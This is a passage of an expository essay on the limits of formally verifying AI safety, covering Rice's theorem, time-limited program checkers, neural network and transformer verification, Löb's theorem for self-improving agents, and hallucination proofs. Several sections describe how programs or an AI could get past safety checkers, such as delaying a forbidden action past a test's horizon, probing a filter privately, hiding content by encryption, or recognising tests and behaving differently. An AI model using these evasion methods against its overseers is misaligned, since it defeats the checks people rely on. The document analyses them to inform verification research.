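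Fox discusses the problem of specification by citing the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property. Any action might conceivably lead to harm, so a specification also has to state how likely the harm must be before the AI should refrain. If it forbade every action with any chance of causing harm, the AI could do nothing. If it set a threshold, somebody would have to choose it and find a way to calculate the probabilities.

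Even with a perfect specification, a safety proof needs a good model of the world. To prove that medical advice will not hurt a patient, we would need a mathematical description of how the patient's body responds to treatment, and probably of whether the patient will follow the advice. If that description is wrong, the advice can kill the patient even though the proof is valid. Software proofs can have a similar problem. Researchers have found that repeatedly reading certain memory chips can change data stored nearby, which software proofs normally assume cannot happen.

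These problems would remain even if somebody could correctly answer any question about a program's outputs, so that Rice's theorem no longer mattered. That person could determine whether an AI would ever send a particular email, but not whether the email would harm anybody.

Russell has suggested that machines could learn what people want by observing them, so that nobody has to write it all down. This may well produce better behaviour, but it makes a proof less informative. If the judge in Melo and colleagues' design were a trained network, we could prove that every output passed the judge's check, but not that the check was correct. A capable AI might also find outputs that the judge would approve by mistake.

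Supporters of verification can reply that a specification does not have to mention harm. Engineers could try to prove that an AI system cannot spend more than $100 without a person's approval, or that it cannot connect to the internet. These claims are about permissions in ordinary software, so engineers would need to model only the computer to prove them. Such limits would prevent some disasters, and they would hold however intelligent the AI was, if the model of the computer was accurate. They would not prevent the AI from persuading a person to approve something harmful.

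AI progress may affect these obstacles differently. The proof of seL4 took a team of experts years, but AI systems can now write formal proofs, so such proofs may soon take much less human effort. A proof assistant can check them even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote them. AI could also help people build better models of the world and notice gaps in a specification, but a proof assistant can't check whether a specification covers everything people care about.

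## How hard do these questions remain for finite machines and ordinary programs?

Real computers have finite memory, so no question about what they do is undecidable. This is a common reply to arguments from the halting problem and Rice's theorem, and it is correct, but waiting for a program to halt or return to an earlier state can take far too long. Even 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 characters of text, have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

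A question about a program can be easy even when the program has a huge number of states. For example, we can see that a program contains no instruction for sending email without stepping through all its states. The reply would therefore still work if some method could always avoid the long wait, but a recent theorem shows that no method can.

### Checking programs that have a time limit

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation, which he calls opening the safe. If the computer stops every program after T steps, the gatekeeper can settle any case by running a copy in isolation for T steps and watching what it does. Pérez-Acle asks whether a gatekeeper could always get the right answer much faster by reading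 the code.

The answer is no, for a reason similar to the one in the halting proof. For any checker, somebody can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It opens the safe if the checker approves it, and does nothing if the checker rejects it. If the checker answered early, the program would have time to prove it wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long that the program reaches its time limit first. On computers where one program can run another with little overhead, this means that

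time the checker needs for this program ≥ a fixed fraction of T,

apart from a small correction. The fraction depends on the checker but not on T. The troublesome program is also short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

Pérez-Acle wrote eight checkers and tested each on the program designed to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full limit was ever right. Another ran the program for half the limit. When the limit was 1,024, it found nothing wrong in the first 512 steps and approved the program, which opened the safe at step 515. Other checkers searched the code for the forbidden instruction, answered at random, or always gave the same answer.

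The theorem also counters the reply about finite memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2<sup>m</sup> states, so if it has not opened the safe within 2<sup>m</sup> steps, it never will. But a checker that is always right about such programs needs a number of steps proportional to 2<sup>m</sup> in the worst case, and nearly as much memory as the largest programs it checks.

These limits apply only to checkers that always give a correct yes or no. A sound verifier can be fast if it is allowed to reject some safe programs, as the eBPF checker in Linux does. Rejecting the self-referential program would do no harm, since nobody has a use for it. The gatekeeper could also let the program run and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. In the worst case, an always-correct check beforehand can't take much less computation than running the program this way.

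The same construction works without a time limit. A program can search for a proof of its own safety that a given verifier would accept, and open the safe if it finds one. If the verifier is sound, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. The program is therefore safe, but the verifier can never approve it. In Pérez-Acle's implementation, this program is about 950 characters longer than the verifier, so the safe programs that a verifier misses can be of ordinary length.

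### Random programs

To find out how often such difficulties arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, each 4 to 24 instructions long. Only 1.6% were unsafe, so a checker that approved everything would have been right 98.4% of the time. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not yet opened the safe. This test did worst on the longest programs.

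| Length of the test | Unsafe programs wrongly approved, at 24 instructions |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in the sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Unsafe programs typically opened the safe between the second and sixth steps. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions on a smaller version of the machine, and every unsafe one had broken the rule by step 6.

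Longer tests did not remove all the errors for a rule about secrets, which required a program to publish the same output whichever of two values a secret had. Suppose a program prints an endless row of 1s, but prints them faster for one value than for the other. The complete outputs are identical, but whenever the test stops, one is longer than the other. Even a test of 4,096 steps wrongly rejected a few of the programs that obeyed the rule, up to 0.37% at the greatest lengths. All of them were of this kind, and the errors were at least on the cautious side.

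The low error rates are evidence about random programs only. Pérez-Acle says the rates do not estimate how deployed AI agents behave, and that generating programs another way would give different rates. He also left out programs whose true status his methods could not settle, which may well include the hardest cases. The paper is a preprint, so other researchers may still find mistakes in it.

A short program written on purpose can be much harder to check than a random one. Tests can find a violation only if it happens before they stop. One of his examples searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. It passed a test of a million steps, which covered the even numbers up to about two million. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

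### What "almost all programs" can mean

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, found a quick method that solves the halting problem for almost all Turing machines, meaning that the share it settles approaches 100% as the number of states increases. The reason the method works makes this result less encouraging for people who want to check programs than it sounds.

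Their machines start at the left-hand end of a tape. A machine that tries to move left from the first cell falls off, and the computation stops without officially halting. Half of all machines do this on their first step. As long as a random machine keeps entering new states, it is equally likely to move left or right at each step, so its position follows a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually returns to its starting point with probability 1. A random machine with enough states will therefore almost certainly fall off before it uses any state twice. The method runs the machine for at most as many steps as it has states, which is nearly always long enough for it to fall off.

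If the tape is endless in both directions, the machine's head cannot fall off it, and the proof fails. For that model, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only the much weaker result that about 13.5% of machines have no instruction leading to the halting state, and so obviously never halt. Hamkins and Miasnikov call it unsatisfactory that the answer depends on such a detail.

They also compare their result with counting computer files. If files that can't run because of errors counted as C++ programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program would be trivial, but nobody would conclude that C++ programs are easy to check. A claim about almost all programs is therefore useful only if the programs people run resemble the ones counted. Vardi's observation that real programs usually terminate for simple reasons is better evidence about ordinary software, because it concerns programs people write.

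### A hard case that people solved

In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues used very small machines to show how hard containment would be in practice. Nobody then knew which five-state Turing machine was the "busy beaver", the one that leaves the most symbols on its tape before halting. Researchers believed that about 40 remaining machines never halt, but they had not proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if such tiny machines are so difficult to analyse, a superintelligence with far more states must be harder still.

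The machine-checked proof described earlier has since settled all of these cases, confirming 4,098 symbols as the record. According to Blanchard and colleagues, most of its methods look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting situation, and has no way out, instead of following the machine step by step. A machine with such a set never halts, just as a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one. A single method of this kind settled more than 99.87% of the machines that were not in simple loops. By contrast, the formal proof for one machine is almost 7,000 lines long.

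This success doesn't mean people can solve every such case. Whether some six-state machines halt depends on questions that the collaborators believe are mathematically hard, and one machine is known to halt only after more steps than anybody could write out, even as a tower of exponents. But the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. The seL4 kernel is far larger than any of these machines, and people were able to verify it because its programmers designed it to be understood. Nobody designed the five-state machines, which Blanchard and colleagues compare to deep-sea life that people find only by exploring. Trained neural networks may be more like these machines than like seL4, since nobody writes their inner workings by hand either.

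### Neural networks

Computer scientists have also studied how hard it is to check neural networks, for example to determine whether any input from an allowed range leads to a forbidden output. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0.

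A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as with a completed sudoku. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. If the problem is to determine whether a neural network can produce a forbidden output, a solution is an input that makes it do so. Anyone can check that input by running the network on it, but there may be no comparably short proof that no such input exists.

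Once we know which ReLUs receive negative numbers, the rest is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs has up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of ReLUs that could receive them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof by Katz and colleagues, which had not shown, for instance, that the offending input could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes easy if there is a fixed cap on the number of ReLUs, because that also limits the number of combinations.

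Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have up to 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The networks were prototypes of a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One property was that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method worked because it could ignore many of the ReLUs, which let it skip most of the combinations. A worst-case result describes the hardest problems in a class, and these turned out to be among the easier ones.

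The questions get harder if a network runs in a loop, with each output becoming the next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) asked whether a looped ReLU network with at most four units in each layer could ever reach a forbidden region.

| Limit on the number of repeats | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| No larger than the written description of the problem | NP-complete |
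| Possibly exponentially larger than the description | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Mathematicians have proved that no method can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, whereas the equivalent claim about NP-complete problems is believed but not proved.

Questions about such narrow networks can be undecidable because Bournez and colleagues allow numbers with unlimited digits, and the digits of a single number can hold a Turing machine's entire tape. On real hardware, four 32-bit numbers have 2<sup>128</sup> possible combinations, so the question is decidable, although nobody could try them all. Bournez and colleagues' results suggest that making networks narrower will not make them easy to check if they run for many steps.

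### Transformers

The known results are even less encouraging for transformers, the kind of network that language models use. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position in a text draws information from exactly one other position. Real models usually blend information from many positions. The transformer accepts or rejects each text, and the question is whether it accepts any text at all. If it accepts exactly the texts that break some rule, the question becomes whether a violation is possible.

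Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the question is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case, answering it takes memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Limiting the precision of the numbers, as real computers do, does not make the question easier. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is just as hard.

The reason is that a small transformer can check an extremely long count. In one family of examples, the transformer's size grows only as a fixed power of a number n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> characters. When n is 10, that is more than 10<sup>308</sup> characters, which no real language model could read. The theorem covers texts of unlimited length, and the question is easier if the text must fit within a model's actual limit. Somebody who found a violation could then demonstrate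 it by running the model, although finding one might still be very difficult.

Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters and may be easier to check. They note that experiments have given conflicting results on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions in training. If training never produces them, the worst case may have little to do with the models people use.

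But real language models are hard to verify even without these extreme examples. Researchers have made substantial progress on simpler networks and run an annual competition for verification tools, but Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few works on verifying transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates them into simpler machines that computer scientists know how to analyse, but the resources this requires grow exponentially.

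### When the worst case matters

If a problem is hard in the worst case, no method can solve every instance both quickly and correctly (for NP-complete problems, this assumes that P ≠ NP, as is widely believed). This doesn't imply that a particular network is hard to check, or even that most networks are. Because these results describe how difficulty grows with size, they imply nothing definite about networks of a fixed size. They also give no reason to expect typical networks to be easy to check, since those could be nearly as hard as the worst case.

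The worst case matters most when something selects for programs that defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle he found as "adversarial rather than typical". His 32-step test wrongly approved only 0.2% of unsafe programs at the greatest length, but an attacker who could run the test privately would need to try only about 500 random unsafe programs to find one that passed. Criminals who write computer viruses similarly try new versions on antivirus software before releasing them. An attacker who knew how the test worked could skip the search and write a program that waits 32 steps before opening the safe. Attackers can also use encryption, because a filter without the key cannot in general tell a harmful encrypted message from a harmless one.

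Selection of this kind doesn't require bad intentions. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning to, because the drug kills those that aren't resistant. If developers keep retraining a network until it passes a safety test, they may end up with one whose faults are those the test can't detect. The danger is greater if the AI benefits from passing, since a capable system might work out what the test checks. So a test that works very well on ordinary software could be nearly useless against an AI that writes programs to get past it.

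People can make a checker harder to fool by keeping the test secret, limiting the number of attempts, or giving the checker far more computing time than the programs it checks. The self-referential program, for example, can't contradict a checker if it has no copy of the checker, or if it runs out of time before the copy finishes. But a secret may leak, and an attacker may find weaknesses without knowing the checker's code.

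A sound verifier offers better protection, because an attacker would have to find a mistake in the verifier, or a kind of harm that its specification left out, to get an unsafe program past it.

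## Can an AI system prove that its own successor is safe?

A sound verifier can protect people from programs that somebody else wrote. An AI system that rewrites its own code could use one in the same way, switching to a new version only after proving it safe. The incompleteness theorems apply almost directly to this design because an agent that acts only on proofs contains a formal system by design, whereas Lucas needed a long argument to connect minds with formal systems.

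Suppose that such an agent may take an action only after proving in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe. It has to decide whether to hand over to a successor that is faster but follows the same rule. If the successor presented a finished proof, the agent could check it line by line. But the successor will find most of its proofs after the handover. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains, the agent therefore has to affirm in advance that every judgement the successor might make is correct. So for each possible action, it needs to prove:

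if PA proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

PA cannot prove this in general, though it seems a modest belief for an agent that already bases its own actions on proofs in PA.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, the same one that Chalmers adapted against Penrose. It holds, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) puts it, for any system at least as powerful as PA:

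if a system proves "if I prove S, then S", it already proves S.

The proof for PA uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and let PA* be PA with "S is false" added as an axiom.

1. PA* proves that PA does not prove S, because S would otherwise be true.
2. If PA does not prove S, then PA* is consistent, since a contradiction in PA* would amount to a proof of S by contradiction. PA* can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
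3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA* is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the assumption that S is false leads to a contradiction in PA, which means that PA proves S.

Let S be the false claim that mixing bleach with ammonia is safe. If PA proved "if PA proves S, then S", it would also prove S. An agent with the general trust it needs would have a statement of this form for every action, and so would prove every action safe. If PA proves only truths, it can prove such a statement only for actions it can already prove safe, and the agent doesn't need to rely on another's proof for those.

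Extending Peano arithmetic (PA) with the axiom "whatever PA proves is true" helps only in part. An agent that uses the resulting stronger system can approve a successor that uses PA, but not one that uses the same stronger system. If a system had an axiom stating that everything it proves is true, including what it proves from that axiom, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to weaken a standard assumption, for example that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

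The successor may still be perfectly safe, and an outsider with stronger axioms may be able to prove it.

### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 paper for MIRI. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents that then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They regarded the obstacle as a puzzle about rational agents, not as a proof that self-improvement is impossible. An agent that trusts its own reasoning but refuses to build a copy of itself seems to have a faulty standard for what it approves.

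The simplest way round the obstacle is a chain of ever weaker systems. Let T<sub>0</sub> be PA, let T<sub>1</sub> be PA plus the assumption that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let T<sub>2</sub> add the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses T<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that uses T<sub>99</sub>, which can approve one that uses T<sub>98</sub>. Each successor has weaker axioms than the agent before it, even if it is better in every other way, and after a hundred handovers the chain ends at T<sub>0</sub>. This limit may matter more in principle than in practice. A designer could start with a billion levels, since a short program can list all the axioms. Most ordinary mathematics also needs none of the added assumptions.

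According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But an infinite chain of trust can leave a task undone, as Yudkowsky showed with an example now called the procrastination paradox. In it, a sequence of agents must ensure that one of them eventually presses a button. Each agent proves that its successor will ensure this, so it doesn't press the button itself, and no agent ever does. A finite chain avoids this problem because the last agent has no successor to leave the task to.

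Another approach restricts the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on an earlier proof that some agents can tile if they can prove certain convenient facts about their surroundings. It shows that a causal graph (a diagram of what influences what) with a particular structure is one suitable kind of environment. This approach is less general, because the agent may find itself in an environment without that structure.

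### Bounded proofs and probabilities

An agent can also limit its trust to short proofs. For any particular claim S, PA can prove that if S has a proof in PA of at most a million symbols, then S is true. There are only finitely many proofs of that length, so checking them all is a finite calculation that can be carried out in PA. If one of them proves S, then PA proves S, and if none does, PA proves that no such proof exists. The agent can therefore approve a successor that acts only on proofs within the limit.

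A limit on proof length would force the successor to ignore longer proofs, which may include its best discoveries. Raising the limit lengthens the proof that the successor can be trusted, so an agent with little time cannot simply choose an enormous limit. A single proof covering every limit would establish general trust, which Löb's theorem rules out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar compromise for self-improving language models. It requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period, and accepts that the system will never be quite optimal.

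The most developed way around the problem replaces proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as proofs come in. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets the prices, which are its probabilities, so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

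A logical inductor learns to trust its future self. If it assumes that next year it will give some statement a probability above 90%, it gives that statement a probability of at least about 90% now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the trust is approximate and never amounts to a proof.

The agent gives up certainty, which most people would accept. A more serious problem is that Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that this self-trust becomes accurate in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The algorithm is also far too slow to run in practice. Finally, the result covers only beliefs, and an agent that hands over control needs to trust its successor's actions as well.

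### Will a safe system stay safe?

Gumbau Mezquita claims a broader limit that does not depend on how the agent reasons. He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. He proves that for some such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version has the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe.

The theorem requires that a program that never answers counts as unsafe and remains unsafe, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe. It also requires that if two programs give the same answers, their next versions give the same answers as each other. Under these conditions, "its safety status stays the same" is a non-trivial semantic property, so the result follows from Rice's theorem. The last condition is quite restrictive, since a rule that edits source code may treat two programs differently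 even if they behave identically.

Gumbau Mezquita's own example is a counterexample to his inference that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change deletes every answer except the one to input 0. No program is safe after that change, so an algorithm that always prints "safety will be lost" is right about every safe program. The only undecidable question in this example is which programs were safe to begin with.

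He also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But a chess program could revise its strategy after every game, forever, while still running every move through the same legality check. One proof about the check would cover all future versions, as long as the revisions could not alter the check. *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions this kind of restriction on which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

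He thinks having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor would itself be a self-modifying AGI that needs supervision. But people can leave a supervisor unchanged while the system it supervises improves, especially if the supervisor is only a small proof checker.

### Can an agent certify its own generality?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capability. He defines an AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a performance measure and a resource budget. This is a sensible response to the no-free-lunch theorems. He then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether that agent is an AGI in this sense. He infers that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying its own generality or its successor's.

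Majumdar's corollary rules out an internal procedure that is correct "over all admissible agents". An agent doesn't need such a general procedure to certify itself, and the corollary leaves open whether it could prove something about itself or about one particular successor. Majumdar's conclusion about self-improvement therefore depends on inferring that no method works in a particular case because no method works in all of them.

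Another problem with the proof is that Rice's theorem covers all programs, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget. A fixed limit on steps can make questions about a program decidable. Some questions about these agents might still be undecidable, perhaps because of how the tasks are described, but this would need a separate proof.

A system can improve itself even if no one can certify that it is an AGI. For example, a program that doubles its own speed without changing its answers has improved.

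### Proofs and tests before each change

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated gate can accept every genuine improvement an AI system proposes to itself and reject every other update. As in the halting proof, the authors show how to construct, for any given gate, an update that the gate judges wrongly, because the update performs well only if the gate rejects it. The result still holds if the gate makes random choices. Keeping the gate's code secret may prevent an attacker from finding such an update, but the update still exists.

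As with containment, a system can easily meet either half of the requirement alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a more useful compromise. It rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected score. Neither Gumbau Mezquita's theorem nor Majumdar's rules out such a system, because it doesn't have to decide every case. When it finds no proof, it keeps its current code.

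Moser and colleagues show that any system that requires proof of improvement before it accepts an update will miss infinitely many improvements. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To prove that an update is an improvement, the system has to prove that its current program would never output 1, and no formal system can prove every truth of that kind. Because of Löb's theorem, a Gödel machine may also have to reject an update whose value depends on proofs that the new version has yet to find.

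Outside evaluators can test a new version without proving anything, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that such testing can't guarantee safety either. He considers any test that examines a finite set of inputs, chosen by a known rule, and passes every system that behaves correctly on them. A sequence of systems can pass this test at every stage and still be unsafe throughout, because each one behaves correctly only on the inputs tested. He acknowledges that whether a real system evolves this way is an empirical question.

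Majumdar similarly proves that evaluators who see a fixed number of tasks cannot judge an agent correctly for every possible mix of tasks, since the agent's failures may be too rare to notice. But evaluators can learn a lot by choosing tasks at random after the system is finished. A system that fails 1% of the time has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 1,000 such tests. Evaluators would have much more trouble detecting a failure that happens once in a billion uses, or one in a system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

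Repeated testing can also go wrong without any deception. Moser and colleagues imagine a benchmark with a time limit. Suppose it has ten tasks, and the first version of a system can solve all of them, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the system fast enough to score on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the tasks. The gate was right about the score every time. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They also note that their impossibility proofs do not cover a gate that consults a human, though the human could still be wrong.

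### Systems that do not rely on proof

The remaining bridge premise is that the agent relies on formal proof. Current language models don't meet this premise, because although they can write proofs, their design doesn't require one before they act. The engineers who train their successors also rely mainly on tests. Löb's theorem therefore limits self-improvement only in agents designed to rely on formal proof.

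Even systems inspired by the Gödel machine have dropped the proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and keep the changes that do well on software engineering benchmarks. The weakness they identify, which is unrelated to incompleteness, is that an agent with a high benchmark score may be a poor starting point for further improvements. They therefore look for a better way to choose which versions to develop.

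A supporter of proofs could reply that confidence high enough for one update can be far too low for a long series. If a system changes itself a thousand times and each change has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37%. This is a good argument for using proofs where they are available, such as for the code that controls a system's permissions, which can stay the same through every update. Such a proof doesn't require the agent to prove that everything its successor will ever conclude is true, which is the step Löb's theorem rules out.

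## Do recent proofs show that language models must hallucinate or cannot reach human-level intelligence?

Löb's theorem has little bearing on language models, because they do not need a proof before they act. Researchers have recently published other impossibility arguments, about language models or about machine intelligence in general. Some argue that any language model must sometimes hallucinate, that is, produce plausible but false statements. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from data would take an infeasible amount of computation. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically, and therefore cannot be reproduced by a computer.

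### Hallucination as disagreement with a function

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input text and changes as it sees more training examples. The truth is a function f, which gives each input its only correct output. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, it disagrees with f on at least one input. Their main theorem is:

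for every language model, there is a computable f such that, at every stage of training, the model disagrees with f on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is a diagonal argument, like the one for the halting problem. All possible inputs can be listed in order, and so can the versions of the model, one for each stage of training. f is chosen to differ from the first version's output on the first input, from the first two versions' outputs on the second input, and so on. The tenth version then disagrees with f on the tenth input and on every later one. A program can compute f by running the versions and choosing some other output.

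This f is defined without regard to facts. If every version of a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, f will count some other text as the only correct answer. The theorem therefore shows that every model is wrong in some conceivable world. Xu and colleagues apply this result to our world on the grounds that "the formal world is a part of the real world". But they build a different formal world to contradict each model, and we have no reason to think that the world built to contradict a given model is the one we live in.

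The theorem also applies to a program that only adds numbers. That program "hallucinates" if f gives every sum as one more than its correct value, but nobody would call the program unreliable. For any computable f fixed in advance, some program computes f, and by the paper's definition that program is a language model that doesn't hallucinate.

The proofs do show that no single training procedure can learn every computable function exactly. The same limit applies to Hassabis's claim that a general system could learn "anything computable".

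Xu and colleagues say their theorem is "inapplicable" to models that use search engines or databases, because these supply information about f that is not in the training examples. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats such aids as indispensable. But a model combined with a fixed database is another program, so the same construction produces an f that the combined program gets wrong. Databases help because people fill them with facts about the world, and developers can choose training data with the same aim.

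Xu and colleagues also list tasks that take too long for a model with limited time, and this part of their paper is closer to practice. One task is to write out every string of a given length using two letters. For length 100 there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings, so any answer presented as the complete list must be wrong. But a model could correctly reply that the list is too long to write.

### A model that says "I don't know"

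Suppose someone asks a model what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, and it replies "I don't know". Most people would call this the ideal answer, but under the definition above it is a hallucination unless f gives exactly those words.

Xu and colleagues seem to overlook this when they discuss practical implications. They write that a model may refuse any number of questions, and that "if an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate". But by their definition, a model that refuses every question hallucinates wherever f gives a real answer, because its output disagrees with f.

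If we stop counting refusals as errors, some useful models never hallucinate. For example, a model could answer only from a list of facts that people have checked and refuse everything else. Xu and colleagues reply that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". That is true, but in the actual world the adding program correctly answers sums that nobody has asked before.

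### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) respond to the theorem without changing what counts as an error. They allow each question a set of acceptable answers and accept that a model can err on infinitely many questions. They also prove a stronger version, in which every possible language model makes errors under the same assignment of acceptable answers. No program could compute acceptable answers for that assignment, because such a program would itself be a language model that made no errors.

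They then prove that the probability of an error can still be made as small as we like, given enough correct training data. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but users see one only about once in a million questions.

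The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data. It outputs the stored answer if there is one and an empty text otherwise. With enough data, it has stored answers to almost every question anyone is likely to ask. It never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, since it gives either a correct answer or none. But an empty text is usually not an acceptable answer, so by the formal definition it hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

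The proof requires an absurd amount of data. If questions use only 26 letters and a space, and nearly all of them have at most 20 characters, its formula gives a requirement of more than 10<sup>30</sup> examples. Suzuki and colleagues use the textbook no-free-lunch theorem to show that no learner can do much better in the worst case. They assume nothing about how answers to different questions are related, so the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" doesn't help with "What is 3 + 2?". Real learners do much better because the answers to real questions are related.

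The result also assumes that the training answers are correct and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so it does not imply that developers will get rid of hallucinations. But it does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the hallucinations people see. If a chatbot invents a court case, the cause must be its data, its training or its limited computing time.

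Suzuki and colleagues also deal with questions that mathematicians have proved unanswerable. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If a model is asked whether the hypothesis is true, it can acceptably answer that these axioms don't settle it. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't force a model to say anything false.

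### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations more to how developers train and test models. It compares a model to a student who guesses when unsure on a difficult exam.

Hallucination arises partly in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A model that generated only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. If the training data don't contain enough information to tell them apart, as with the birthday of an obscure person, a model that gives a date anyway will often be wrong.

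Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because most tests give no credit for admitting it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The table gives the average score for guessing.

| Chance that the guess is right | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost 1 point | Wrong answers cost 3 points |
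|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If a benchmark doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know", however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They think adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough.

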